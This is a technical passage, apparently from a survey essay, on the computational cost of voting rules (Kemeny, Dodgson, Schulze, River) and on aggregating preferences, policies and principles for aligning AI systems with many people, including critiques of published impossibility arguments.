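An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees a result within some factor of the best. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) describes several for Kemeny's rule. The simplest picks a voter at random and returns that voter's ranking, which on average has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. Ordering the alternatives by Borda score gives at most five times the minimum, and a method based on linear programming gives at most four thirds.

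Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy went further in 2007 with an approximation scheme that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time. But its running time is doubly exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess. For an excess of 10%, 1/ε is 10, and the running time involves a number such as 2^(2^10), which has 309 digits. The scheme is therefore too slow for most practical uses.

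A ranking with slightly more disagreements than the minimum can have a different winner. In the earlier example, the Kemeny ranking A > B > C has 120 disagreements and B > C > A has 130, only 8.3% more. A program that guarantees a result within 10% of the minimum could therefore elect B and put A, the Kemeny winner, last. A guarantee of four thirds of the minimum allows up to 160 disagreements, so any of the three alternatives could win. The Borda ordering, B > A > C, is also within that limit, with 150.

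An approximate rule is therefore a different rule, and it may lack the properties that made the original attractive. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking method that treats all alternatives alike, respects a Condorcet winner (an alternative that beats every other head to head) and is consistent. Consistency means that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, merging their ballots produces it too. Any method that sometimes returns a different ranking must lack at least one of these properties. Two organisations could also run different approximation programs on the same ballots and announce different winners, even though both results satisfy the approximation guarantee.

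Approximation is often unnecessary. If every alternative in one group beats every alternative outside it, all Kemeny rankings put that group on top. A program can then solve the two groups separately and still find an exact Kemeny ranking. If 30 alternatives split into two groups of 15, the subset method finishes in a fraction of a second instead of 16 minutes.

Dodgson's rule, which counts the swaps an alternative needs to beat all the others, is harder to approximate. Brandt and colleagues describe two polynomial-time methods that, for m alternatives, overestimate the number of swaps by a factor of at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1). This factor is about 2.8 for 10 alternatives and 7.5 for 1,000. No polynomial-time method can do much better unless P equals NP.

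A method with such an approximation factor can still pick the wrong winner. If three alternatives need 10, 11 and 12 swaps, a method accurate to within a factor of two could score them 18, 16 and 14, which reverses their order. Approximating the order directly is also hard. With m alternatives, it is NP-hard to decide whether one is the Dodgson winner or ranks among roughly the last 6√m, which for 10,000 alternatives means the last 600.

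But changing the rule can also improve it. Under Dodgson's rule, with four or more alternatives, a winner can lose because some voters ranked it higher. The result can also change if every ballot is replaced by several identical copies. This second defect matters for sampling because Bhattacharyya and Dey's most general guarantee covers only rules that depend solely on the share of voters with each ranking, and Dodgson's rule also depends on the number of voters.

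Nicolaus Tideman proposed a simplified version of Dodgson's rule that has neither defect. It elects the alternative with the smallest total margin of defeat. In the example, A loses to C by 20, B loses to A by 30, and C loses to B by 50, so A wins, as under Dodgson's rule. The calculation needs only the pairwise matrix and a few additions. Like Dodgson's rule, the simplified rule favors alternatives that are close to beating all the others, but it does not count swaps.

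### Rules that are easy from the start

Several other rules elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one and run in polynomial time. One is the Schulze method, which the Wikimedia Foundation and several Pirate Parties have used for internal elections. With 30 alternatives, it takes on the order of 27,000 steps, compared with 970 billion for Kemeny's rule using the subset method. It would be fast enough for a system that holds a simulated vote at every prompt.

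Ranked pairs, which Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each majority that would not complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts B over C (margin 50) and A over B (30), then rejects C over A (20). The result is A > B > C, the same as under Kemeny's rule. Brandt and colleagues note that ranked pairs can be seen as a quick, greedy search for a Kemeny ranking.

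Like ranked pairs, the River method takes the majorities in order of size and rejects any that would complete a cycle. It also rejects any majority against an alternative that has already lost an accepted contest. Heitzig first described the rule on a mailing list in 2004, and *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) formally defines and analyses it. Each alternative except the winner ends up with exactly one accepted defeat, so m alternatives leave only m − 1 majorities to look at. In the example, River accepts the same two majorities as ranked pairs and elects A. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2025) reduced River's running time from about m⁴ steps to about m² × log m, or from a trillion to some ten million for 1,000 alternatives.

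Under all three methods, unlike Kemeny's rule, adding near-copies of an alternative does not harm the original. This could matter for a system that drafts many responses to a prompt, since some are likely to be almost identical. Under River, adding an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative also does not affect the winner. Under the Schulze method and ranked pairs, somebody could change the winner by proposing such an alternative, even though it could never win.

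The substitutes have drawbacks too. Kemeny's rule is the only consistent ranking method that treats alternatives alike and respects Condorcet winners, so all other methods that do both lack consistency. According to *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022), no known method in this family satisfies positive involvement, which requires that adding voters who rank the winner first never makes it lose. *Split Cycle* (2020) shows that ranked pairs is also vulnerable to spoilers, which are losing candidates whose entry makes another candidate lose. The substitutes can also disagree with each other, as ranked pairs and River do in a six-alternative election that Döring and colleagues analyse, where they elect different winners.

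### The cost of breaking ties fairly

Ranked pairs and River both need an order in which to consider majorities of equal size. A fixed list, such as alphabetical order, is fast but favours some alternatives in advance. Following one chosen voter's ballot treats the alternatives alike but gives that voter special power. Accepting every alternative that wins under at least one possible order avoids both problems, but it makes ranked pairs hard to compute. Brill and Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether an alternative wins ranked pairs in this sense is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP.

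River avoids this problem. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2026; released December 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds all the neutral winners. The algorithm uses River's extra condition. Suppose three majorities of margin 10 all go against the same alternative and, whichever order is used, one of them is accepted. Then that alternative cannot win, and the algorithm can ignore all smaller majorities against it without working out which of the three comes first. A single pass through the majorities can therefore cover every order.

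They tested the algorithm on artificial elections with no Condorcet winner. With seven or more alternatives, programs that tried every order failed repeatedly to finish within 30 minutes, for both River and ranked pairs. The new algorithm took less than 0.1 seconds on the same elections. The comparison did not include faster programs for ranked pairs that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, so the practical gap may be smaller.

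Ties between majorities are rare when millions of people vote on a short list, but sampling makes them more common. With 100 voters who rank every alternative, a margin must be an even number from 0 to 100, which leaves 51 possible values. Thirty alternatives form 435 pairs, so many pairs must have the same margin. A system that polls a small simulated electorate at every prompt would encounter such ties constantly. Neutral tie-breaking can leave several winners, and a system that has to act on one can draw lots.

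## When the alternatives are texts, policies or sets of principles

Elections usually have a short list of candidates, but an AI system often has too many alternatives to list. A language model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments at each step can produce about 10^94 different responses of just 20 fragments. A system that makes many decisions in a row needs a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. With 6 actions and 243 situations, there are about 10^189 possible policies. If people can accept or reject each of 100 principles, there are about 10^30 possible sets. Kemeny's rule is already impractical for 50 alternatives. With this many, even the Borda count fails, because no program can keep a total for each alternative.

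People can judge only a tiny part of such a space, so a system trained on their judgments must generalise to new prompts and responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that it must also generalise from the raters to everyone else.

### A model of each voter

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a voting system to decide which group of people an autonomous vehicle should hit when its brakes have failed and it must hit one. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pairs of accidents and asked which one the vehicle should choose. The data contain 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

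The system first learns a model of each voter. It describes an accident by 23 numbers, such as how many women, athletes or dogs would die and whether they were crossing legally. Each voter has a list of 23 weights, β, and the model predicts that the voter chooses accident x over accident z with probability

Φ(β · (x − z)).

The term β · (x − z) multiplies each difference between the accidents by its weight and adds up the results. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the sum is zero. The system fits the weights to the voter's answers the same way RLHF fits its scores. The fitted model can compare any two accidents, including ones nobody has seen.

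Next, the system averages the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. When a dilemma arises, it scores each option with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. With ten options, this takes 230 multiplications.

This shortcut still counts as voting because of a property called swap-dominance. The averaged model gives every ranking of the options a probability, which can be read as the share of voters who hold that ranking. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in this model a higher-scoring option always swap-dominates a lower-scoring one. They also proved that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option do worse because a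 voter ranked it higher. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin all meet these conditions, so the system's designers need not choose among them.

The rules choose the same winner because averaging has removed the patterns that can lead to different ones. Among the 100 ballots in the earlier example, no alternative swap-dominates another. Forty participants rank A, B, C and none rank B, A, C, which favours A over B, but 35 rank B, C, A and none rank A, C, B, which favours B over A. Plurality and Borda could therefore elect different winners from these ballots, which a single averaged model cannot represent.

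To measure the loss, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the Borda winners from the separate voter models, which they estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

Averaging can cause errors because voters with larger weights count for more. Suppose two options differ only on one feature, on which the first scores one unit higher. Sixty percent of voters give the feature a weight of 1, and 40% give it a weight of −2. The separate models predict that the first group chooses the first option 84% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so the first option wins with about 51%. But the average weight is −0.2, so the summary picks the second option. Voters with larger weights here are those who answer more consistently, and it isn't obvious that they should have more influence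 for that reason.

The comparison also assumes that the individual models are correct. In simulations with 20 voters, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. Visitors to Moral Machine gave only about 14 comparisons each. In a related project for a food charity in Pittsburgh, many participants answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

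Noothigattu and colleagues average the models because a vehicle has only a split second to decide and cannot consult millions of them. But the Borda count requires less computation than this suggests, because it uses only the pairwise matrix, which can be computed directly from the voters' separate models. For ten options and 1.3 million voters, that takes about 300 million multiplications and 59 million evaluations of Φ, or about a second or two on one processor core. By the sampling bound in the previous section, 57,000 randomly chosen models would put every entry within one percentage point, in about a twentieth of the time. A designer could therefore keep the disagreements between voters, but would then have to choose a voting rule.

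### Policies for sequences of decisions

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider systems that make a sequence of decisions. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The process is the same for everyone, but each person has their own reward function, which gives the value of taking each action in each state.

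A program can easily add up everyone's rewards and find the best policy for the total. But doubling all of one person's rewards could change that policy without changing the person's preferences. Someone who learns rewards by observing behaviour cannot tell the original rewards from the doubled ones. Ranking the policies avoids this problem, but nobody can rank 10^189 of them.

Alamdari and colleagues solve this by using volume to measure a policy's position in a ranking. They represent each policy, including policies that choose actions at random, as a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each state. The points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, which a program can describe with a manageable number of linear equations. A policy's position in a person's ranking is the share of the polytope's volume occupied by policies that the person likes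 less.

Two fair rules run in polynomial time in this setting, given a standard randomised method for estimating volumes. The first, the proportional veto core, lets any x% of the people block x% of the policies. A program can find a policy that no group can block by letting each of the n people in turn remove the 1/n of the volume that they like least. The second, maximum quantile fairness, picks the policy whose lowest ranking by any person is as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues proved that there is always a policy that every person likes at least as much as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies.

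Ordinary voting rules are harder to compute. The plurality winner is the policy that is ideal for the most people, and finding it is NP-hard. The proof starts with a network and treats each point as a person. Each link becomes a state in which the two people it joins want different actions, so no policy can be ideal for both. Finding the plurality winner therefore means finding the largest group of points with no links between them, a well-known hard problem. It is hard even to find a policy that is ideal for a number of people within a factor of roughly √n of the maximum.

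The number of people is still not what makes the problem hard. With a fixed set of states and actions, a program could try every deterministic policy, however many people there were.

Approval voting is also NP-hard if people approve only policies that beat more than a fixed share of the others, and that share is at least seven eighths. If they approve any policy that beats 37% of the others, the problem is easy, because there is a policy that everyone approves. The complexity of the Borda count in this setting is an open question, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect that it is NP-hard.

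Maximum quantile fairness approximates Borda. If everyone likes a policy at least as much as a share q of all policies, its Borda score is at least q times the maximum, so maximum quantile fairness always achieves at least about 37% of the maximum. This guarantee is weak, because the policy at the centre of the polytope also meets it and is chosen without using anyone's preferences.

Both rules did much better in simulation than the guarantee suggests. Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time, a problem with 243 states and 6 actions. With ten simulated people, every rule finished in under ten minutes, after up to two hours of sampling to estimate the volumes. Maximum quantile fairness spread the benefits most evenly and Borda came close, while adding up rewards almost ignored one person. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands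 of people, states and actions will require better algorithms. Sampling people would not reduce the number of states, and a chatbot has a different state for every possible conversation.

### Principles that must be consistent

People can also vote on the principles that an AI system should follow. Suppose 100 participants vote on three principles for a chatbot:

- P: Help adults who ask about betting.
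- Q: Never help children with betting.
- R: Never ask or guess a user's age.

A chatbot can follow any two of these but not all three. It can follow P and Q by checking ages, P and R by helping everyone, or Q and R by helping no one. Suppose 40 participants accept only P and Q, 35 accept only Q and R, and 25 accept only P and R.

| Principle | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| P | 65 | 35 |
| Q | 75 | 25 |
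| R | 60 | 40 |

Each participant's judgments are consistent, yet majorities accept all three principles. The numbers match those in the earlier example of a majority cycle. The field of judgment aggregation studies the more general problem of combining yes-or-no judgments on linked issues into a consistent set, and such a cycle is one case of it.

A natural extension of Kemeny's rule picks the consistent set that disagrees with the fewest of the participants' judgments. Accepting P and Q and rejecting R disagrees with 35 + 25 + 60 = 120 judgments, the fewest of any consistent set, so the chatbot must find out its users' ages.

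With three principles, a program has eight sets to check, and the number doubles with each extra principle. De Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, reports that computing the outcome is NP-hard for every rule in the literature that guarantees a consistent result. He argues that this picture is too pessimistic, because the proofs allow any logical formula to link the issues.

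The problem becomes easy when every link involves only two principles, because the majority's judgments are then always consistent and Kemeny's rule returns them. For example, if a link required the system to accept at least one of two principles and a majority rejected each, the two majorities would overlap, so somebody would reject both. That would contradict the assumption that every participant is consistent.

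This result doesn't cover the betting example, because the link there involves three principles. But that link is a Horn formula, a restricted form that can also express rules such as "if we hire both researchers, we need another office". With Horn formulas, Kemeny's rule is still NP-hard, but a variant of ranked pairs runs in polynomial time. It skips judgments that would create an inconsistency, just as ranked pairs skips those that would create a cycle. In the example, it accepts Q, then P, and skips R, which gives the same result as Kemeny's rule.

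The choice of rule can also matter more than the links between issues. One rule minimises the largest number of disagreements with any single participant, and de Haan proved that computing its outcome is NP-hard even if the issues have no links.

For an AI system, writing down the links between principles may be harder than computing the result. Principles such as "be honest" and "be kind" conflict only in some situations, and somebody must decide which combinations count as inconsistent before any of these aggregation rules can run.

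### Statements written by a language model

In the 2016 Brexit referendum, voters could choose only to leave the European Union or to remain, even if a compromise would have had more support. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use this example to argue for using language models to write new alternatives. They propose generative queries, in which the model writes a statement meant to win the support of a given group, and discriminative queries, in which it predicts how much a given person would agree with a given statement. People describe their views in their own words, so they don't have to rank anything.

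Fish and colleagues use these queries to summarise the views of n people in k statements. Their procedure searches for the statement and group of n/k people that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It assigns the statement to that group, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest. If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. Roughly, this means that no group of at least n/k people can find a statement they would all rate above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The guarantee covers every possible statement, not just those the model wrote.

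The researchers tested the procedure on US abortion policy. A language model turned the free-text opinions of 100 people into five statements, which the researchers matched to equal-sized groups in a new sample of 100. Eighty-four people in the new sample said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

The number of participants does create a difficulty in this procedure, because a generative query about everyone must include everyone's opinions and language models accept only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about people's preferences, any procedure with the same guarantee needs either queries that grow in proportion to the number of participants or an exponential number of queries. If preferences have a limited VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used in Qiu's work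 on sampling issues, random samples are enough and the queries need not grow with the population.

Models also make mistakes, and the original guarantee fails when they do. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces it with one that weakens gradually as the errors grow. For example, if predictions of agreement can be off by a few levels, the guarantee may protect only groups that are larger or have worse statements. The procedure can be run without knowing how large the errors are, but finding out how strong the guarantee is requires measuring them by asking people.

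The Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) looks for one statement that a whole group can support. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes its two rounds of voting. Participants first write down their opinions. A language model drafts 16 group statements, a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner. The system does this four times. The participants then rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method chooses among them. Participants can criticise the result, and the system uses their criticisms to write revised statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants in Tessler and colleagues' study preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

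The system uses the Schulze method, but Kemeny's rule would also have been fast enough. With 16 statements, the Schulze method takes about 4,000 steps, and the subset method for Kemeny's rule takes about 17 million, or less than a fiftieth of a second. The system avoids searching the huge number of possible statements by considering only a few, so its results depend on whether those few include a good one and whether the predicted rankings are right. If the predictions are wrong, the Schulze method still calculates a winner correctly, but from rankings that the participants don't hold. The participants' own vote provides a check, but it cannot restore a statement that the simulated vote wrongly eliminated. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by letting AI agents write and rank the statements on people's behalf, and it also uses the Schulze method.

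Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method because it can override a minority in favor of a slight majority. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements, which everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the method selects it. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but this doesn't guarantee influence for each group.

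Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core instead. A group making up 30% of the population could block a statement if all its members preferred more than 70% of what the model would write to that statement. To find a statement that no group can block, their algorithm generates many statements, picks a random person, deletes that person's least favourite, and repeats until one is left. The number of statements and people it needs does not depend on the size of the population.

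That number can still be large. Suppose the organiser accepts a 0.1% risk of failure and allows a tolerance of 10 percentage points, so that the group of 30% must prefer more than 80% of the possible statements. About 70 random statements would almost certainly include a suitable one, but to identify it, the proof requires about 14,000 statements and as many randomly chosen people. Few people would read thousands of statements to name the worst, so in practice a model would have to predict their answers. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate those predictions are. It also depends on what the model tends to write, since this determines how many statements a group must prefer before it can block one.

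### Satisfying everyone or as many people as possible

Some questions about huge sets of alternatives become easy if preferences have a simple form. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that an AI system chooses between pairs of options with known features and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. They summarise the system's behaviour as an impact vector, with one number for each feature. For example, if a chatbot picks the more detailed of two answers 80% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from random choice, its impact on detail is 0.3 times the average difference in detail across all the choices it faces. A person's benefit, compared with random choice, is the sum of these numbers after each is multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

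The possible impact vectors form a polytope and total welfare is a linear function on it, so maximising welfare is a linear optimisation problem, for which fast methods exist. The solution is to average people's weights and pick whichever option scores higher on the averaged weights, much as the Moral Machine system does. A designer can also limit the harm to any person or group, because each limit is another linear condition.

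These results depend on utilities being linear. If someone values detail only when an answer is correct, the designer must add a feature that combines detail and correctness. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow such additions, but each one requires more information from every participant. Adding up welfare also requires a common scale for different people's weights, which is why Alamdari and colleagues use rankings.

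Linear utilities do not make every goal easy. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study lotteries, which choose at random among several options. For example, a company might send 90% of its traffic to a powerful model and 10% to a more cautious one. Each person accepts a lottery if its average value to them reaches their minimum. In the paper's example, no single option is acceptable to all three people, but they all accept a lottery that gives the options probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

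| Person | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

If everyone's values and minimums are known, a program can quickly find a lottery that everyone accepts or prove that none exists, because each person adds one linear condition. If people only answer yes or no to proposed lotteries, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of people, because anyone not asked might refuse.

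In a population of millions, there may well be no lottery that everyone accepts. An organiser might then try to satisfy as many people as possible, but Choo and colleagues show that this is NP-hard even if every value is known. The program must select whose conditions to ignore, and there are 2^n possible groups among n people.

When there are few options, a program can get around this by checking a limited set of lotteries. Each person's minimum sets a straight boundary between the lotteries they accept and those they reject, and at least one of the best lotteries lies at a point where these boundaries meet each other or the edge of the set of possible lotteries. With three options and a random sample of 1,000 people, there are at most about 500,000 such points, which a program can check, but with ten options there can be more than 10^21.

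## Arguments that aligning AI with everyone is computationally impossible

The hardness results so far apply to particular rules or kinds of alternatives. Some researchers claim more generally that no realistic amount of computing could align an AI system with everyone's values. Whether their arguments apply to aggregation depends on which task they call alignment.

### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no system trained with RLHF can be representative, tractable and robust at once. They call this the alignment trilemma. In their example, raters in San Francisco find a response helpful because it is direct, while raters in Tokyo find it harmful because it is impolite. Capturing both views requires more varied raters, but their disagreements make the reward model noisy. Stronger limits on what the model may learn suppress the noise, but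 they also push the model towards the majority's preferences. Sahoo and colleagues say that developers currently sacrifice representativeness by collecting 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar raters, and that true global representation would need 10 million to 100 million samples.

They define representativeness in terms of an average. A policy π is the system's way of responding, and V_h(π) is the value that person h places on it. The reward model gives an estimate of the policy's value, V̂(π), and the policy is ε-representative if

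−ε ≤ V̂(π) − (average of V_h(π) over all people) ≤ ε.

A training procedure is tractable if the samples and operations it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. A policy is δ-robust if its average value to people stays above a minimum, V_min, with probability at least 1 − δ under a randomly drawn perturbation. Perturbations include manipulated prompts, corrupted training data and changes over time.

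For ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, Sahoo and colleagues claim that a global system needs at least on the order of

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

operations to be both representative and robust. Here d is the number of dimensions of context and n is the number of people. They do not define κ.

The argument depends mainly on the factor 2^d. If 50 yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether the user is a child or the topic is medical, can each change what people want, there are about 10^15 combinations of features. Unless people's values in one combination help predict their values in another, the developer has to learn about each combination separately, and an attacker can look for one that the developer missed. Faster computers would barely help, because each extra feature doubles the work.

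### What the trilemma's bound depends on

The definition of representativeness requires only an accurate estimate of an average, which is much less than the word suggests. If values lie between 0 and 1, the 38,000 random people from the earlier sampling example are enough to estimate one policy's average value to within 0.01. With ten million people, the error would fall to about 0.0006. Training compares many policies, but by the same formula, only about 107,000 people are needed to estimate the averages for a million policies at once, provided each person's values for all of them are known.

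Sahoo and colleagues do not derive their figure of 10 million to 100 million. It would be reasonable if the system had to be accurate for each of several hundred or several thousand groups, but their definition does not mention groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats average utility, the utility of a subgroup, personalised utility and a robust aggregate as different possible targets, and the choice among them changes how much data a developer needs.

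An accurate average also does not make a policy good. A policy that everyone hates is perfectly representative under the definition if the reward model correctly predicts that they hate it. RLHF may also be unable to estimate the average, because it collects comparisons rather than values. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations with different average values can produce identical comparison data, so no number of comparisons and no amount of computation can tell them apart.

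The exponential term does not depend on the number of people. A single person's wishes would be just as hard to learn if they changed unpredictably across 2^50 contexts. In practice, people's values follow patterns, and reward models rely on these patterns to generalise. The patterns may fail in unusual situations, so robustness is a serious concern, but it applies equally to a system that serves one user.

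The robustness definition is also easier to test than the bound implies, because it concerns random perturbations. If a policy passes about 6,900 random tests without failing, a developer can be 99.9% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, however many contexts there are. Passing such tests may still be difficult. Sahoo and colleagues also discuss the stricter goal of finding the policy that does best under the worst possible perturbation. They note that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, but their definition does not require it.

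A chatbot that answers every prompt with the same apology would meet all three definitions if V_min were low enough, and Sahoo and colleagues do not say how high V_min must be. The chatbot's average value is easy to estimate, and no prompt can manipulate it. Any impossibility must therefore come from requiring good responses across a huge number of contexts.

The printed bound also has n in the denominator, which implies that adding people makes the task easier. With d = 50, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ set to 1, the bound is about 10^16 operations for a million people but only 1.4 × 10^12 for eight billion. One processor core running a billion operations a second would complete the smaller number in about 23 minutes. Even 10^16 is tiny compared with the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

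The position of n may be a mistake, because elsewhere Sahoo and colleagues give a sample requirement that rises in proportion to the population. Moving n to the numerator would raise the bound to about 10^28 operations for a million people. But doubling the population would then only double the work, as would adding one yes-or-no feature.

Sahoo and colleagues say they prove the trilemma, but their paper includes no proof, and in its limitations section they call their derivations "complexity sketches" that may overstate the resources needed in specific settings. They also estimate that current systems have an error of about 0.3 and so could improve greatly before reaching any theoretical limit. Their criticism of narrow rater pools does not depend on the bound, because a developer with 1,000 similar raters can recruit more varied ones, and the main expense is the raters' time.

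### Agreement among a million people

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives proofs that depend much more on the number of people. Nayebi models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M tasks, such as being helpful or being honest. Each task has up to D possible situations and an objective that gives every situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the situation, send each other their estimates of the score, and revise their beliefs in response. They succeed if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every two agents end up with estimates within ε of each other on every task.

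Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can always succeed after a number of messages on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The first term covers the messages that bring the agents from different starting beliefs to a common one, a step that becomes harder as the number of situations grows. The second covers the messages they then need to reach agreement. This is an upper bound, so the agents may need far fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound. For some tasks and starting beliefs, every possible method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication.

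The argument is strong because it assumes ideal agents, which reason perfectly, never lie and receive every message intact. Real people and AI systems do none of these things reliably, so Nayebi argues that whatever is hard for his agents can only be harder in practice.

The table shows the formulas' results for one million agents, one task and tolerances of 0.01, ignoring constant factors. It omits the upper bound's first term, a trillion times D, which is smaller than the second term unless D is astronomically large. The last row is for an ordinary vote in which each person ranks ten alternatives.

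| | Growth with N | One million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's upper bound, second term | N⁷ | 10^50 messages |
| Nayebi's lower bound | N² | 6.6 trillion bits |
| A vote on ten alternatives | N | 22 million bits |

If each agent sent a billion messages a second, 10^50 messages would take far longer than the age of the universe. But the lower bound is about 830 gigabytes, or less than one megabyte per person. Nayebi describes his bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be enormous with a million agents. The theorems therefore leave open whether agreement among a million ideal agents would be easy or impossible.

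Much of the N⁷ comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree. There are about N² pairs, so to keep the total risk of failure below δ, the proof limits the risk for each pair to about δ/N². The number of messages grows with the inverse square of that risk, which contributes N⁴. Another N² comes from assuming that agents can only pass messages around a ring. If the agents instead exchanged messages with a central server and only had to agree with it, the same steps would give N³, reducing 10^50 messages to 10^26.

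*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does better still. It studies parties who make predictions together over many days, such as a doctor and a diagnostic program. The parties need not be perfectly rational, but each one's predictions must be right on average, given its own latest prediction and the other party's. Two parties then need at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds to agree to within ε on all but a share δ of days, or 1,000 rounds if ε and δ are both 0.1. Adding more parties does not increase the number of times each one must speak, and it is enough for one central party to meet the accuracy condition with each of the others. But the parties can correct their predictions because they learn the true outcome at the end of each day, and nobody can reveal the true answer to a disagreement about values in this way.

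Voting does not require this agreement. Each participant submits one ballot, and a million rankings of ten alternatives fit into less than three megabytes. In the earlier example with 100 participants, the 60 who do not rank A first need to accept the procedure, but they can keep their views after A wins.

In Nayebi's model, requiring the AI system to agree with each person also requires people to nearly agree with each other. If the system's estimate is within ε of everyone's, any two people's estimates are within 2ε of each other. A system that gives one answer can therefore match everyone's judgment only if those judgments are already nearly the same, which excludes the cases where voting is useful.

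The model also gives all agents the same objective for each task, so they can disagree about how a situation will score only because they have different information or beliefs. It doesn't cover two people who know the same facts but want different things from a chatbot. One could treat each person's satisfaction as a separate task, but then a million people would have to agree on a million tasks, and each of them would have to learn what all the others want, whereas an election requires only the vote totals.

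Nayebi's most dramatic number also arises with only two agents. It is an upper bound for agents with limited computing power who must be statistically hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners. For one task and generous tolerances of one half, the bound has about 19 trillion digits. He also proves that agents who learn by sampling need on the order of 1/p samples to notice a disagreement about an event with probability p. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a billion cases, they need about a billion samples. This sampling requirement is an obstacle to making AI systems safe, but it would exist even if a system had only one user.

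He recommends narrowing the task to a short list of values that people can agree on, because the number of objectives M appears in every bound. He also recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous. Reducing 1,000 objectives to 10 divides the lower bound by 100 and the second term of the upper bound by a million. He suggests corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown, as a suitable core. Somebody still has to choose the list, but if a million people do so by voting on a few proposals, the votes are easy to count.

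### Central planning and the calculation debate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a still larger task in mind when they call the optimisation of humanity's aggregate preferences intractable. They imagine a single powerful AI system that infers everyone's preferences, combines them into a measure of social welfare and then acts to maximise it. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 provides the usual justification for such a measure. Suppose that all people and the system maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

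U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no system could maximise this sum, citing a dispute among economists about central planning. The dispute began in 1920, when Ludwig von Mises asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. In a market economy, a company can add up the prices of steel, labour and land and compare the total with what the line would earn. If the state owns all the means of production, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then have no common unit for comparing a tonne of steel with a month of an engineer's time.

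Planners might calculate the prices instead. Enrico Barone showed in 1908 that an efficient socialist economy would have to satisfy the same kind of equations as a competitive market. But Vilfredo Pareto counted 70,699 equations for an economy with only 100 people and 700 goods. In 1935, Friedrich Hayek argued that a real economy would have hundreds of thousands of unknowns, and that planners could not solve for them in a lifetime with the methods of the time.

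The computational version of this argument has become much weaker over time. If Pareto's equations were linear, a standard method would solve them in under three days on one processor core, or in about four minutes on a thousand cores.

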